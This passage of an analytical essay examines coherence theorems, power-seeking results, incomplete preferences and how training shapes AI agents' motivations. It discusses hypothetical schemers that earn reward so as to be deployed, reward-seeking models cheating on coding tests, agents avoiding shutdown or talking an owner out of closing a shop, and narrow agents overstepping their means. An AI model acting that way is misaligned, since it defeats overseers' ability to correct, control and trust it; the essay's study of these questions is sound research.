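For example, suppose a coding agent can, on average over many projects, fix b bugs and make a program s per cent faster, for any b and s with b² + s² ≤ 100. If it fixes six bugs and makes the program 8 per cent faster, it maximises 6b + 8s, which comes to 100. Eight bugs and 6 per cent would give 96, and ten bugs with no gain in speed would give 60. The agent therefore acts as if 1 per cent of speed were worth one and a third bugs.

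Without convexity the result can fail. Suppose the agent has one project and three possible plans: fix ten bugs, make the program 10 per cent faster, or fix four bugs and make it 4 per cent faster. Neither of the first two plans beats the third, balanced plan on both counts, but no weights favour the balanced plan. Equal weights give it 8 and each alternative 10, and unequal weights help one of the alternatives even more. The agent could still be maximising something else, such as the smaller of the two results. If it could split its time between the first two plans, the achievable set would include fixing five bugs and making the program 5 per cent faster, and the balanced plan would be wasteful. Many small jobs with a shared budget come close to convexity, as does tossing a coin between plans if the user cares only about averages, but one large, indivisible job may not.

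The theorem also does not determine the weights. An agent that fixes eight bugs and speeds up the program by 6 per cent is as efficient as one that fixes six and speeds it up by 8 per cent. A weight can be zero, so a consistent, efficient agent may ignore speed altogether, even if the user badly wants a faster program.

The theorem also doesn't cover results that aren't on the list. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters imagined choosing two apples over three because the three have worms, which looks like a mistake if you only count apples. Leaving a result off the list can also hide harm. If the shop counts sales but not complaints, an agent that misleads customers can still be efficient. Later results can be left out too. An agent that sends so many emails in March that customers unsubscribe may get the highest possible March sales, and the weights on March sales don't take April into account.

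An agent with more than one task can be efficient on each and still fall short overall. Suppose the coding agent fixes six bugs and gains 8 per cent on one project, then fixes eight bugs and gains 6 per cent on an equally hard one. Each result is efficient on its own, but together they total 14 of each, whereas using equal weights both times would have given about 14.1 of each. To get the most from the two projects combined, the agent has to use the same weights on both. But the loss here is only about 1 per cent, which training might hardly penalise, and it counts as a loss only if somebody adds the results up. If the projects belong to two users with different preferences, they want the agent to change the weights.

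### Final states and the steps before them

The weighted sum treats a whole plan as one choice. But an agent that works for a week makes thousands of choices, and each affects which ones come later. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, deals with such sequences. In its model, the agent sees the full state of the world at each step. That state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent's policy depends only on the time and the current state. Each final state has a value, and the agent earns no reward before the end.

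In this setting, some policies are optimal only when all the final states are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. The theorem shows that these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

The proof works backwards from the end. A state is worth as much as the best final state that the agent can still reach from it, so

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

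where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value. Now take an example from the comments on the theorem, in which an agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and either door gives access to prize rooms A and B. Its policy picks A from the front and B from the side. If the policy is optimal, the choice at the front shows that A is worth at least as much as B, and the choice at the side shows the reverse. So they are worth the same. If the policy makes similarly inconsistent choices between B and a third room, all three are worth the same. Once a chain of this kind takes in every final state, the policy can be optimal only if nothing matters. If the chains leave some groups of final states unconnected, a value function can rank the groups in the order in which the policy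 chooses between them.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an agent that could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Staying in the kitchen when it starts there reveals that it ranks the kitchen at least as high as the garden, and staying in the garden reveals the reverse. Only indifference about where it ends up explains both choices.

The argument here depends on preferences over final states, as two small changes show. If the agent earns a point for each step on which it stays still, staying still becomes optimal, as in Shah's construction. If the final state instead records which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes, so the two routes never lead to the same state and no choice contradicts another. Byrnes pointed out more generally that if the agent always starts in the same place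 and no two routes lead to the same state, any route it takes can be the best way to wherever it ends.

Different routes arguably never lead to exactly the same place in the physical world either, because everything an agent does leaves traces. In Byrnes's example, a physicist with unlimited knowledge could restate someone's preference for never using their little finger as an absurdly long preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes thinks this is mostly an irrelevant technicality, because many routes lead to the same place as far as anyone can measure. If an agent cares what a history ledger shows on 1 January 2050, it can do as it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger. But if nobody can alter the ledger, Byrnes would say the agent really has a preference about history.

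A task score also groups many histories into one outcome, as the theorem requires, because identical code passes the same tests however the agent wrote it. If the user also reads the agent's log and marks down some of its methods, histories that produce the same code can count as different outcomes.

Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies the same idea to an agent's estimates of value. In his example, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. A move that can't apply, or that would take the number out of range, leaves it unchanged. Only the final number earns points. To play well, a program can store the best score still available from each number on each turn. From 23, the four moves lead to 25, 22, 23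 and 70. The value stored for 23 on turn 5 must therefore equal the highest of the values stored for those four numbers on turn 6.

Suppose the program has stored 40 for 23 on turn 5, but the four later values are 12, 15, 9 and 30. These values are inconsistent, and an observer can check this from the moves the game allows, without knowing the goal (how many points each final number earns). This kind of consistency is much more useful than Shah's because an agent can fail to have it. But if the rules may also award points along the way, ten points for moving from 23 to 70 on turn 5 would make the stored 40 correct. Rewards like this can make any set of stored values consistent, so the check can detect errors only where the agent earns nothing until later.

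Wentworth contrasts long-range planning, where consistency is a demanding requirement, with short-term preferences that even a rock's behaviour would fit. Byrnes thought this contrast left too much out. His *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* separates preferences over future states from other kinds. Someone might want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act honourably along the way. They plan ahead, but the final state of their bank account doesn't explain everything they do.

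Wentworth and Lorell expect the theorem to survive small errors. If a policy comes within some margin of the best, they expect it to choose inconsistently between A and B only when the values of A and B differ by no more than about that margin. But they say that uncertainty about the current state destroys the proof, because a value for each state no longer makes sense when the agent doesn't know which state it is in. A coding agent rarely knows everything about the program it is changing, so the theorem doesn't directly cover such an agent, though it illustrates how consistency can be a substantive requirement.

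### How the outcome space affects the value of keeping options open

The choice of outcomes also affects what an agent has reason to do. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to state A, or continue, after which it can choose state B or state C. There are six strict rankings of the three states, and each state comes first in two of them. The agent therefore has reason to continue under four of the six rankings, because continuing lets it choose between two states. This holds without assuming that the agent wants to survive.

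Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results of this type for a large class of environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down. They attach rewards to states and define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it can do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect 2/3, because it takes the better of two draws, and one that can choose among three can expect 3/4.

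These averages depend on how the rewards are drawn. If the only reward is for being shut down, shutdown gives the agent the most power on this definition. Turner and colleagues therefore consider rearrangements of the same rewards among the states. If the states available on one side include a copy of those on the other, plus extras, at least as many rearrangements favour the side with the extras as favour the other side. The agent must also care about states beyond the next one. If it doesn't, and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, moving towards more options has no advantage in their main example.

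The count changes if outcomes are defined as histories. Suppose the agent has two buttons. If it continues, one leads to B and the other to C. After shutdown, both still click but do nothing. If these ineffective clicks count as part of the outcome, there are four histories, two with shutdown and two without. Of the 24 strict rankings of these histories, 12 put a shutdown history first, so there is no longer a majority that ranks avoiding shutdown first.

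The result depends on whether outcomes include the agent's actions, not on the length of the history. Suppose the buttons turn a lamp on and off, and the agent presses one of them on each of ten steps. If an outcome is only what the lamp did, continuing allows all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. Shutdown allows only the one in which the lamp stays off, which the agent could also produce by continuing. Getting the top-ranked sequence therefore requires continuing in 1,023 of every 1,024 rankings. If an outcome also includes the agent's actions, meaning its choice about shutdown and its presses afterwards, there are 1,024 histories with shutdown and 1,024 without, so the rankings again split evenly. Turner likewise concluded that preferences over full histories of actions and observations imply nothing general about what the best policy does, and that a typical best policy looks like random twitching.

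So when developers judge an agent by results alone, they put it in the kind of outcome space where keeping options open is useful for most rankings. That strengthens the argument from usefulness, but we can't predict what an agent will do just by counting rankings, because developers don't pick one at random. If they reward the agent for accepting shutdown when asked, they can put A at the top. The agent may also learn something other than the ranking they use to reward it.

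Turner and colleagues assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, and they leave extending the theory to learning systems for later work. In a follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli dropped this assumption because the real world isn't fully observable and trained agents needn't be close to optimal. They found that many ways of making decisions are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes, and that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. A general-purpose assistant that takes on whatever project its user describes seems closer to a retargetable system than to an optimal agent. But the tendency holds across possible targets, so it doesn't show how the assistant will behave with the target it has.

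### Preferences with gaps

All these results are weaker than the claim that an efficient agent has one complete ranking of outcomes. In the discussion of the toy theorem, a co-author said that when people asked why AI systems would have preferences over ordinary resources, he used to answer that developers will train systems to use those resources efficiently, because people care about them and can measure them. This is close to the argument from usefulness. He now prefers to say that a system that carries out long-term plans must act roughly as if it maximised utility over distant things. The critic agreed that training for usefulness would constrain an AI's preferences a lot, but thought that getting from there to an agent that maximises a resource was a huge step, because an agent can have sensible preferences about a resource while leaving many pairs of outcomes unranked.

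*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, centres its objection on the axiom of completeness, which allows only preference and indifference. Thornley describes a third attitude, a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between two pots of ten dollars. If somebody adds a dollar to one pot, you prefer it, so you were indifferent before. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If adding a dollar to the egg still doesn't make you prefer it, you have a preferential gap, even if you would pick one when forced. *The shape of incomplete preferences*, by Nau, shows that without completeness, but under otherwise standard axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences, and a single one may not be enough. A coding agent of this kind might treat 1 per cent of speed as worth anything between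 half a bug and two bugs, and prefer one plan to another only when that plan is better at every rate in the range.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can end up with an option worse than one it gave up. Suppose it prefers fixing five bugs to fixing four, but has no preference between either of these and making the program 6 per cent faster. It could plan to fix five bugs, switch to the speed-up, and then switch to fixing four bugs, without either switch going against its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up fixing five bugs, it would keep the speed-up rather than switch to fixing four. If its preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices, this rule never makes it act against a preference. The toy theorem doesn't exclude such an agent, because the theorem covers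 only agents with no memory apart from the current state.

A commenter replied to Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose an agent names the amount it would pay to switch from any possible world to any other. If no cycle of switches can lose it money, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but not the label "coherence theorem", because the result rules out cyclic preferences but doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The commenter had also pointed out that the set-up assumes completeness, since an agent that can name a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences. They otherwise agreed on most of the substance.

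Wentworth and Lorell argued that gaps in an agent's preferences do lead it into dominated strategies. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answered them with formal proofs. Petersen's agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless another of those plans beat it at an earlier point. The agent can't be forced into a sure loss and doesn't fall into one by accident. This also holds under uncertainty if the agent uses backward induction, working out what it would do at the end and then reasoning back to the present.

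The remaining worry is trammelling, in which such an agent gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He also proves that when an agent doesn't foresee all its choices, gaps in its preferences close only if new options appear, and the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far the gaps can close. A commenter on his piece thought Petersen's argument changed the meaning of "trammelling", and that the rule simply "frontloads all the trammelling" into the moment when the agent picks its plan.

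On the two coding projects, an agent with gaps in its preferences might choose six bug fixes and an 8 per cent speedup for one and eight fixes and a 6 per cent speedup for the other, and so get less of both in total than it could have. If it plans the projects together to avoid that loss, it has to give bugs and speed the same relative weights on both, and from outside it will look like an agent with complete preferences about them. But it could have used other weights, and it had no preference for the ones it used. Thornley and Petersen have therefore shown that avoiding waste doesn't require complete preferences, but not that an observer would often see the difference in an agent that plans far ahead over a fixed list of results.

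A task score goes further than any of these arguments because it supplies a ranking from outside. The developer sets the weights that the theorem about several results left open. If each bug earns one point and each per cent of speed earns two, then five bugs earn 5 points, a 6 per cent speed-up earns 12, and every combination of the two is ranked. An agent that picks arbitrarily between them will lose points, and training will push it towards the speed-up.

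Training ranks only the outcomes it compares. If developers compare each attempt only with other attempts at the same task, the score doesn't rank a proved theorem against a finished program, and an agent with a gap between them loses no points. That would change if the tasks shared a budget of computing time, as advertising and discounts shared the shop's budget, and the developers also graded the total. Equal scores also leave gaps. Two programs that pass every test may differ in how easily a human can read them. Making one clearer earns no points, so training on those tests gives the agent no reason to rank them. Thornley wants to use gaps deliberately to design agents that don't resist shutdown, and a score that never compares the relevant outcomes would at least not close those gaps.

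## Whether the model, the run or the whole process has to be consistent

A task score ranks outcomes, but it doesn't identify what is pursuing the highly ranked ones. When an AI finishes a project, that supports the conclusion that the whole process that produced the result kept working towards it. People tend to conclude more than this, that the model itself has the aim and sticks to it. But the model may have done good work without having that aim in any other setting.

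At least three things could be consistent. The first is the trained model, the fixed set of numbers (called weights) that every copy shares. The second is a single run of that model on one task. The third is the larger process, made up of people, ordinary software and many runs.

### One project at three levels

Suppose a company wants to move its payroll program from an old database to a new one. An engineer splits the work into 40 tasks. For each task, a control program starts a fresh run of the same model and tests the result. If the tests fail, it discards the work and starts another run. Run 12 deletes a column that run 7 added, because its instructions left out what the column was for. The tests fail, the control program restores the column, and run 13 does the task properly. Three weeks later the payroll program works on the new database.

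The process as a whole consistently pursued its aim. Run 12 followed its own instructions but worked against the project. That same week, another customer used the same model to move a program from the new database to the old one, and that went well too. If the model preferred the new database in every setting, the second customer should have got worse work.

A process can also be far more reliable than any of its runs. Suppose each run succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the tests catch every failure. The company then needs about 50 runs to finish the 40 tasks. Without tests and repeats, the chance that all 40 tasks succeed is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. Conversely, every run can succeed while the process as a whole achieves nothing. For example, one team may ask for runs that delete stored results to save memory, while another asks for runs that store them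 again to save time, and the company pays for both.

Outcome-based training scores runs and changes the model. It favours runs that stick to their task and a model that produces such runs across all the tasks developers grade. Those tasks call for different and sometimes opposite results, so a model that pursued the same outcome every time would score worse. Customers add pressure for consistency when they choose between whole processes, but a supplier can respond with better tests as well as a better model. The argument from usefulness therefore supports consistency most strongly for processes and fairly strongly for runs. For models, it supports only some general disposition, such as following instructions or getting a high score.

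### Long tasks and consistent minds

The same distinction came up in an online exchange about whether AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable. The writer who started it was doubtful, partly because people pursue the two in different ways. They gain power to act by earning money, befriending the powerful or taking courses, but sort out their conflicting desires by going on long walks, taking psychedelic drugs or trying a very different way of life. The writer argued that coherence takes self-knowledge while capability mostly takes knowledge of the world, so a mind with limited time has to trade one against the other. Children and language models also learn a great deal from others before they can reflect on any of it, so they end up with a tangle of habits that nobody can easily inspect. The writer didn't present this as a proof, and the comparison with people is loose, since developers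 can change a model's weights without waiting for it to reflect.

A commenter replied that tasks require coherence, whatever minds are like. A complicated task takes many actions, often in several fields and over a long time, and all of them must serve the same result. The longer and more varied the task, the more closely anything that completes it will resemble an agent with that task as its goal. AI companies compete to build systems that can do longer tasks, so they are already training for coherence.

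The writer basically agreed and had raised a version of this reply in the original note. But a process that achieves its goals can be coherent over time without the minds inside it becoming more coherent. The writer thought this would be good news, since many accounts of AI risk concern aims that are stored in a model's weights and so present in every run.

The commenter also defended a version of the internal competition argument that Byrnes mentions, in which drives that plan ahead will restrain the short-sighted ones and bargain with each other until a highly capable mind has made itself coherent. The writer answered that this follows only if the drives are what shapes the mind, whereas data and environment usually shape it more and might never reward long-term behaviour. The writer added that other drives might combine against one that tried to dominate them. The writer also doubted that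 a drive has a goal, since it may be something much simpler, and the commenter conceded having spoken loosely on that point.

In one thought experiment, two ferrets operate a person like a robot. One wants bagels and the other wants to argue online. If the arguer drops a box of 100 bagels to type for five minutes, and the eater sells the phone to buy three bagels, both get less than they could have got by cooperating, so they have a reason to act as one agent. This is a good account of why conflicting drives within one run might come to work together, but it is less convincing across runs. If one drive is active only when a model writes code and the other only when it gives advice, they never interfere with each other, so a compromise would not help satisfy either.

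Lasting memory could change this. An agent that remembered all its projects might lose out on one because of what it did on another, so the case for consistency within a run would extend to everything it did. The writer saw no real need to link runs in this way. Another participant pointed out that AI companies are openly working on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while in use. The participant also thought that early reasoning models built for use as agents liked completing tasks in general. The writer replied that such a model would try to get more tasks, whereas current ones mostly just carry out the instruction they have. The participant, however, cited tests that pointed to aims beyond a single run.

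DragonGod (2023), in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, had earlier objected to the idea that intelligent systems maximise a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Evolution selected mammals for survival and reproduction, yet they value play, friendship and love for their own sake, and which of these guides them depends partly on the situation. One commenter accepted that drives depend on context, but expected an agent to resolve conflicts between the drives it cares about most. It could do so without becoming a maximiser of one function everywhere, which would go against its existing preferences. A critic pointed out that the agent might still build a separate machine that did maximise one function. DragonGod answered that people can create sophisticated AI only through search processes such as training, which don't produce such machines. The critic thought somebody determined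 enough could always put a mind inside a loop that scores its plans. That seems possible, but users' demand for finished projects doesn't give anyone an obvious reason to do it.

### Relative and absolute coherence

People in these discussions also use "coherence" for different quantities. One participant in a related discussion proposed the names "relative coherence" and "absolute coherence" for two of them. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together towards a task. The participant suggested that Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now.

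Suppose a firm of ten people finishes nine features a year and could finish ten if it were better organised, while a firm of 100,000 people finishes 50,000 and could finish 100,000. The small firm achieves 90 per cent of what it could and the large one 50 per cent, but a customer who needs 1,000 features this year has to hire the large one. Something similar can happen in one mind. A student who learns theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else can solve more problems than before, even though their knowledge is less well organised.

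A system that works against itself, in the sense used by the argument from usefulness, fails at relative coherence, but users mostly pay for absolute coherence. If two systems have the same means, the better organised one gets more done, but developers don't hold the means fixed from one model to the next. A new model that is much more capable and slightly worse organised will still replace the old one. Another participant suggested that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence, but admitted having no evidence for this. An agent with limited effort to spend may also do better to spend it on the task than on making itself more coherent.

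One reply was that this matters little in practice, because AI companies want systems that can solve new problems through long chains of steps, and such systems have to keep their steps consistent. This is a good reason to expect more coherence in absolute terms, but such systems could still be very wasteful, as large firms are.

Low relative coherence doesn't make a system safe either. The participant who proposed the two terms said that a young civilisation of orcas would be much better off next to a roundworm than next to humans, even if the roundworm is more coherent than humans are.

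### Different motivations with the same score

Even if training produces a model whose runs reliably score well, the model's motivation is still an open question. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, gives a method for predicting which motivations training would favour. It treats an AI (here, a set of model weights) as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions are predicted to bring about some result. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions bring reward. To predict which patterns will last, a forecaster draws a graph of causes and effects and uses it to estimate how far each pattern's actions help that pattern keep its influence once the AI is in use.

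The essay's main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that rates the work. Suppose there are ten tests, one of them mistaken, and the reward model gives up to five points. An AI that only wants to write a correct program passes nine tests and gets, say, four points from the reward model, for a total of 13. Three other kinds of AI could get the full 15:

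- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as keeping its influence over what the AI does.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It earns reward so that developers will put it to use.
- A kludge has a bundle of narrower motivations that happen to add up to the highest reward, such as passing every test, including mistaken ones, and pleasing the reward model.

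The reward is 15 in each case, so training doesn't favor one over another, but they could behave very differently later. A schemer would probably try to gain power. A fitness-seeker might keep doing whatever earns reward. A kludge might behave much as it did in training, or in some way nobody foresaw. A follow-up by the same author, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, objects that people often fail to distinguish the possible motives when they see AI systems earn reward by cheating. A competent reward-seeker might find new ways to get reward as it became more powerful, while a kludge fitted to its training tasks would be less likely to carry out unprecedented plans.

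Something other than selection therefore has to settle the matter, and the known considerations conflict. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than many special ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term goals than forms of reward-seeking, which favours schemers, although one commenter objected that counting goals is not a valid argument without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. Speed favours kludges, because acting on a habit is quicker than working out why reward would be useful. A model that only ever earned reward might lose any further goal that reward once served.

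What the model learned before this training also matters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, two models with equal scores could have different motives because their developers refined different characters.

The kludge matters most for whether the trained model has to be consistent, since a model that is a kludge can have different motives in different settings. Anthropic researchers have studied a model that cared about cheating on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Training works against kludges to some extent. When none of the AI's habits suits a task, but a more general motivation it already has would have earned the reward, training strengthens that motivation. But if developers use only a handful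 of reward schemes, one habit for each may be enough.

Developers can also look for differences that the reward doesn't reveal. They might make an AI a real offer of high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants only reward should accept. One that wants to keep its influence should refuse, as should a schemer, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. An AI with the motives its developers intended would also refuse, so this test catches only some of the bad cases. The follow-up also acknowledges that the approach leaves out what an AI might conclude from reflecting on its own motives, and that such reflection could matter more than anything else.

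### Consistent answers about the state of the world

Another way to look for aims at the level of the model is to ask it what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. One was "You receive a pet parrot", and another described AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, with the descriptions in both orders, to measure how often each model chose each option.

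They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that weren't used in the fit, one ranking plus some noise describes the model well.

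The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle like the one in the fruit example. Random answers would form circles 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight ways to answer three such questions are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

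Each question was a separate run with no memory of the others, so this is evidence that the models themselves are consistent. But task success could hardly have supplied these preferences directly, because coding tests don't reward preferences such as wanting a parrot, and the models were comparing descriptions, not producing results. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resemble each other, and suspect this is because the models are initially trained on similar text. Training on tasks may have helped indirectly, by making the models better at comparing things. These results show that a model can have a fairly consistent ranking of world states, but not that usefulness produces one. A more relevant test would be to ask a model about passed tests, finished projects and hours of computing, and then check whether it makes the same trade-offs when it works.

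Later studies have also questioned how much the rankings mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer. A forced choice can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, because the model has to pick an option, but a neutral answer alone doesn't show whether the model has a gap or is indifferent.

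A model's choices also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on choices of this kind while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten lives for one might become about 25 for one, or about four. In a related experiment on how models rank countries, the most capable of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its choices significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, compared with 15 for a small Llama model. This suggests that a model has definite exchange rates only within a given setting, although its rough order of categories persists across settings.

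*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the numerical judgements that models make on a person's behalf fit together. If a model estimates that somebody would pay $80 for a coffee machine and $50 for a toaster, it should also estimate that they'd want $30 to swap the first for the second. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models could still rank options in a stable order, but an agent that divides a budget between several results also needs consistent rates for trading one result against another.

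Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. The rankings they fitted for seven models predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The work was no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize.

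The models could do better work, though. When the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that they had to perform well, quality rose in 25 of the 28 combinations. Prizes that most models learn to regard as harmful made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman also discuss an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Neither study rules out stronger motives in more capable models, which Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test, or in projects much longer than an essay.

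## Whether an agent can care about only part of the world

The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote equally good essays whether the prize was 1,000 lives or nothing. Such a system could write very good essays of consistent quality without caring about anything else. A common reply to the argument from usefulness is that if competence can be confined to one domain in this way, a company could have an agent that works hard on its code and has no interest in the rest of the world.

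An agent can be limited in at least four ways, and it may have some of these limits without the others:

- Results: the agent cares about only part of the world, such as whether one program passes its tests.
- Means: the agent considers, or has access to, only some actions, such as editing that program's files.
- Time: the agent cares about results only up to a certain date.
- Authority: somebody else decides when the task starts and ends, and the agent goes along with it.

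A candidate who will do anything to win Thursday's council election is more dangerous than a volunteer who hopes to end world hunger and spends her evenings answering a charity's phone. The candidate's aim is much narrower and its deadline is near, but the candidate would use any means to achieve it, while the volunteer uses very few.

### The chess engine

A chess engine has all four limits. It receives a position, searches through sequences of legal moves, returns the move that looks best, and then does nothing until it receives another position. In May 2026 a critic of coherence arguments used this example to show that a system can be far better than any human at something and still do only that. A chess engine never tries to hack its way out of the game or upset a human opponent with insults, although either might help it win more games.

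Coherence arguments apply to a chess engine. It will give up its queen to force checkmate four moves later, and it doesn't waste moves that it needs. The argument from usefulness applies too, since users wanted wins, developers kept the programs that won, and those programs pursue winning positions very consistently. But these are positions on a chessboard, so pursuing them consistently doesn't imply that the engine would seek power or money.

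An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to good code and 0 to bad code, whatever else happens, is a utility maximiser. People who infer danger from coherence assume that a utility maximiser would break any rule, cares about the whole future, and always wants more resources. The critic replied that this describes only maximisers whose preferences cover the state of the whole world and ignore their own actions.

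The critic expects companies to want limited agents for ordinary business reasons. For example, a firm that worries about losing all its files to a faulty agent will restrict what the agent can access. The critic thinks that, at roughly human levels of ability, an agent that cares only about its code would perform no worse than one with broader concerns. These reasons get weaker as systems improve and users hand over broader decisions. The critic was also unsure whether anybody could deliberately build a very powerful agent with preferences about only part of the world.

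### When nobody can list the means

The main objection is that a chess engine affects only the board because it can only make legal moves, not because its aim is narrow. A faster computer would help it win, but it can't get one by moving chess pieces. Suppose a language model has the same aim and a command line on the computer that hosts the game. It can edit the file that records the position, download a stronger engine or slow down its opponent's program. Its aim is just as narrow, but the programmer no longer decides in advance which actions it can consider.

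Most valuable work is closer to the second case. An agent asked to speed up a website may find the cause in the database, a setting at the hosting company or another firm's software. Users pay for such agents partly because they find solutions that nobody listed. Limiting a chess agent to legal moves doesn't rule out any way to win, because the rules define winning, but any similar limit in a project, a business or a research programme may rule out the best solution.

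Even an agent with a small aim may go to great lengths to achieve it. Suppose an agent cares only that a particular house is still standing in 50 years, with a utility of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Smoke alarms give the house a 95 per cent chance, rebuilding it in stone raises this to 98 per cent, and taking control of the river upstream raises it to 99 per cent. Gaining enough influence over the government to prevent a war might raise it to 99.5 per cent. Each step increases expected utility, so an agent with no other preferences takes every step it can. Capping its utility at 1 doesn't limit how much it will do to raise its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995.

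A small preference about everything else can stop this. If the agent also loses 0.02 for each major disruption it causes, it will still rebuild in stone, which gains 0.03, but it will leave the river alone. It is hard to get that preference into the agent, because a score based on the house doesn't supply it, and an agent that ignores the rest of the world has no reason to spare it. For example, if a developer scores an agent that cools a data centre only on temperature and electricity, the agent will use any amount of water to save a little power.

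The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to an inference people often make, that an agent will seize survival and resources because they may help with one of its aims. The agent may have other aims, such as respecting what people want, that count against doing so. To predict what it will do, we'd need to know all its aims and how much weight each has. Many aims would also suffer badly in a catastrophe, as a shopkeeper's would if there were no customers left. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that the theorems by Turner and colleagues support a tendency to avoid shutdown, but not the stronger claim that agents will pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe.

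Both objections seem right, but neither refutes the house example. An agent with one small aim and no restrictions on how it pursues that aim could be dangerous, so a small aim isn't enough to make an agent safe, although the example doesn't show that training produces agents with only one aim.

### A bug, a shop and a disease

How much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the task. Suppose a company gives the same general-purpose agent three jobs. The first is to fix a program that shows customers in Samoa the wrong date. The agent gets the program's files, a test and half an hour. Everything it needs is in the files, and once the test passes it has almost nothing left to gain. Renting a thousand computers to check the fix might make it slightly more certain, but it has no account to rent them with. All four limits hold here, and the user loses nothing because of them.

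Next, the company asks the agent to run a shop for a year and judges it by the bank balance on 31 December. Money is now both the result and a means of getting more, so the agent never has enough. The company can restrict the means by allowing the agent only to set prices, write advertisements and order up to $5,000 of stock a week. This rules out many frauds, but it also rules out renegotiating the lease, which might have added more to the balance than any change in prices.

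The deadline causes trouble of its own. An agent that cares only about the balance on 31 December has no reason to order stock for January, and it would happily sell the shelves in the last week of the year. Moving the deadline back a year only postpones this. Authority is harder to limit as well, because if the owner decides in June to close the shop, an agent that wants the highest December balance has a reason to talk her out of it. (How well current systems run businesses over a simulated year is a separate question.)

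The last job is to cure a disease. Nobody can list the means in advance, because finding them is most of the work. If the company limits the agent to existing drugs, it may exclude the cure. A cure would affect patients all over the world, and the work could take decades. Still, human researchers make progress under ethics committees, fixed budgets and drug regulators that they don't control. Limits on means are therefore compatible with ambitious research if somebody outside the project sets and enforces them.

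### Drexler's services

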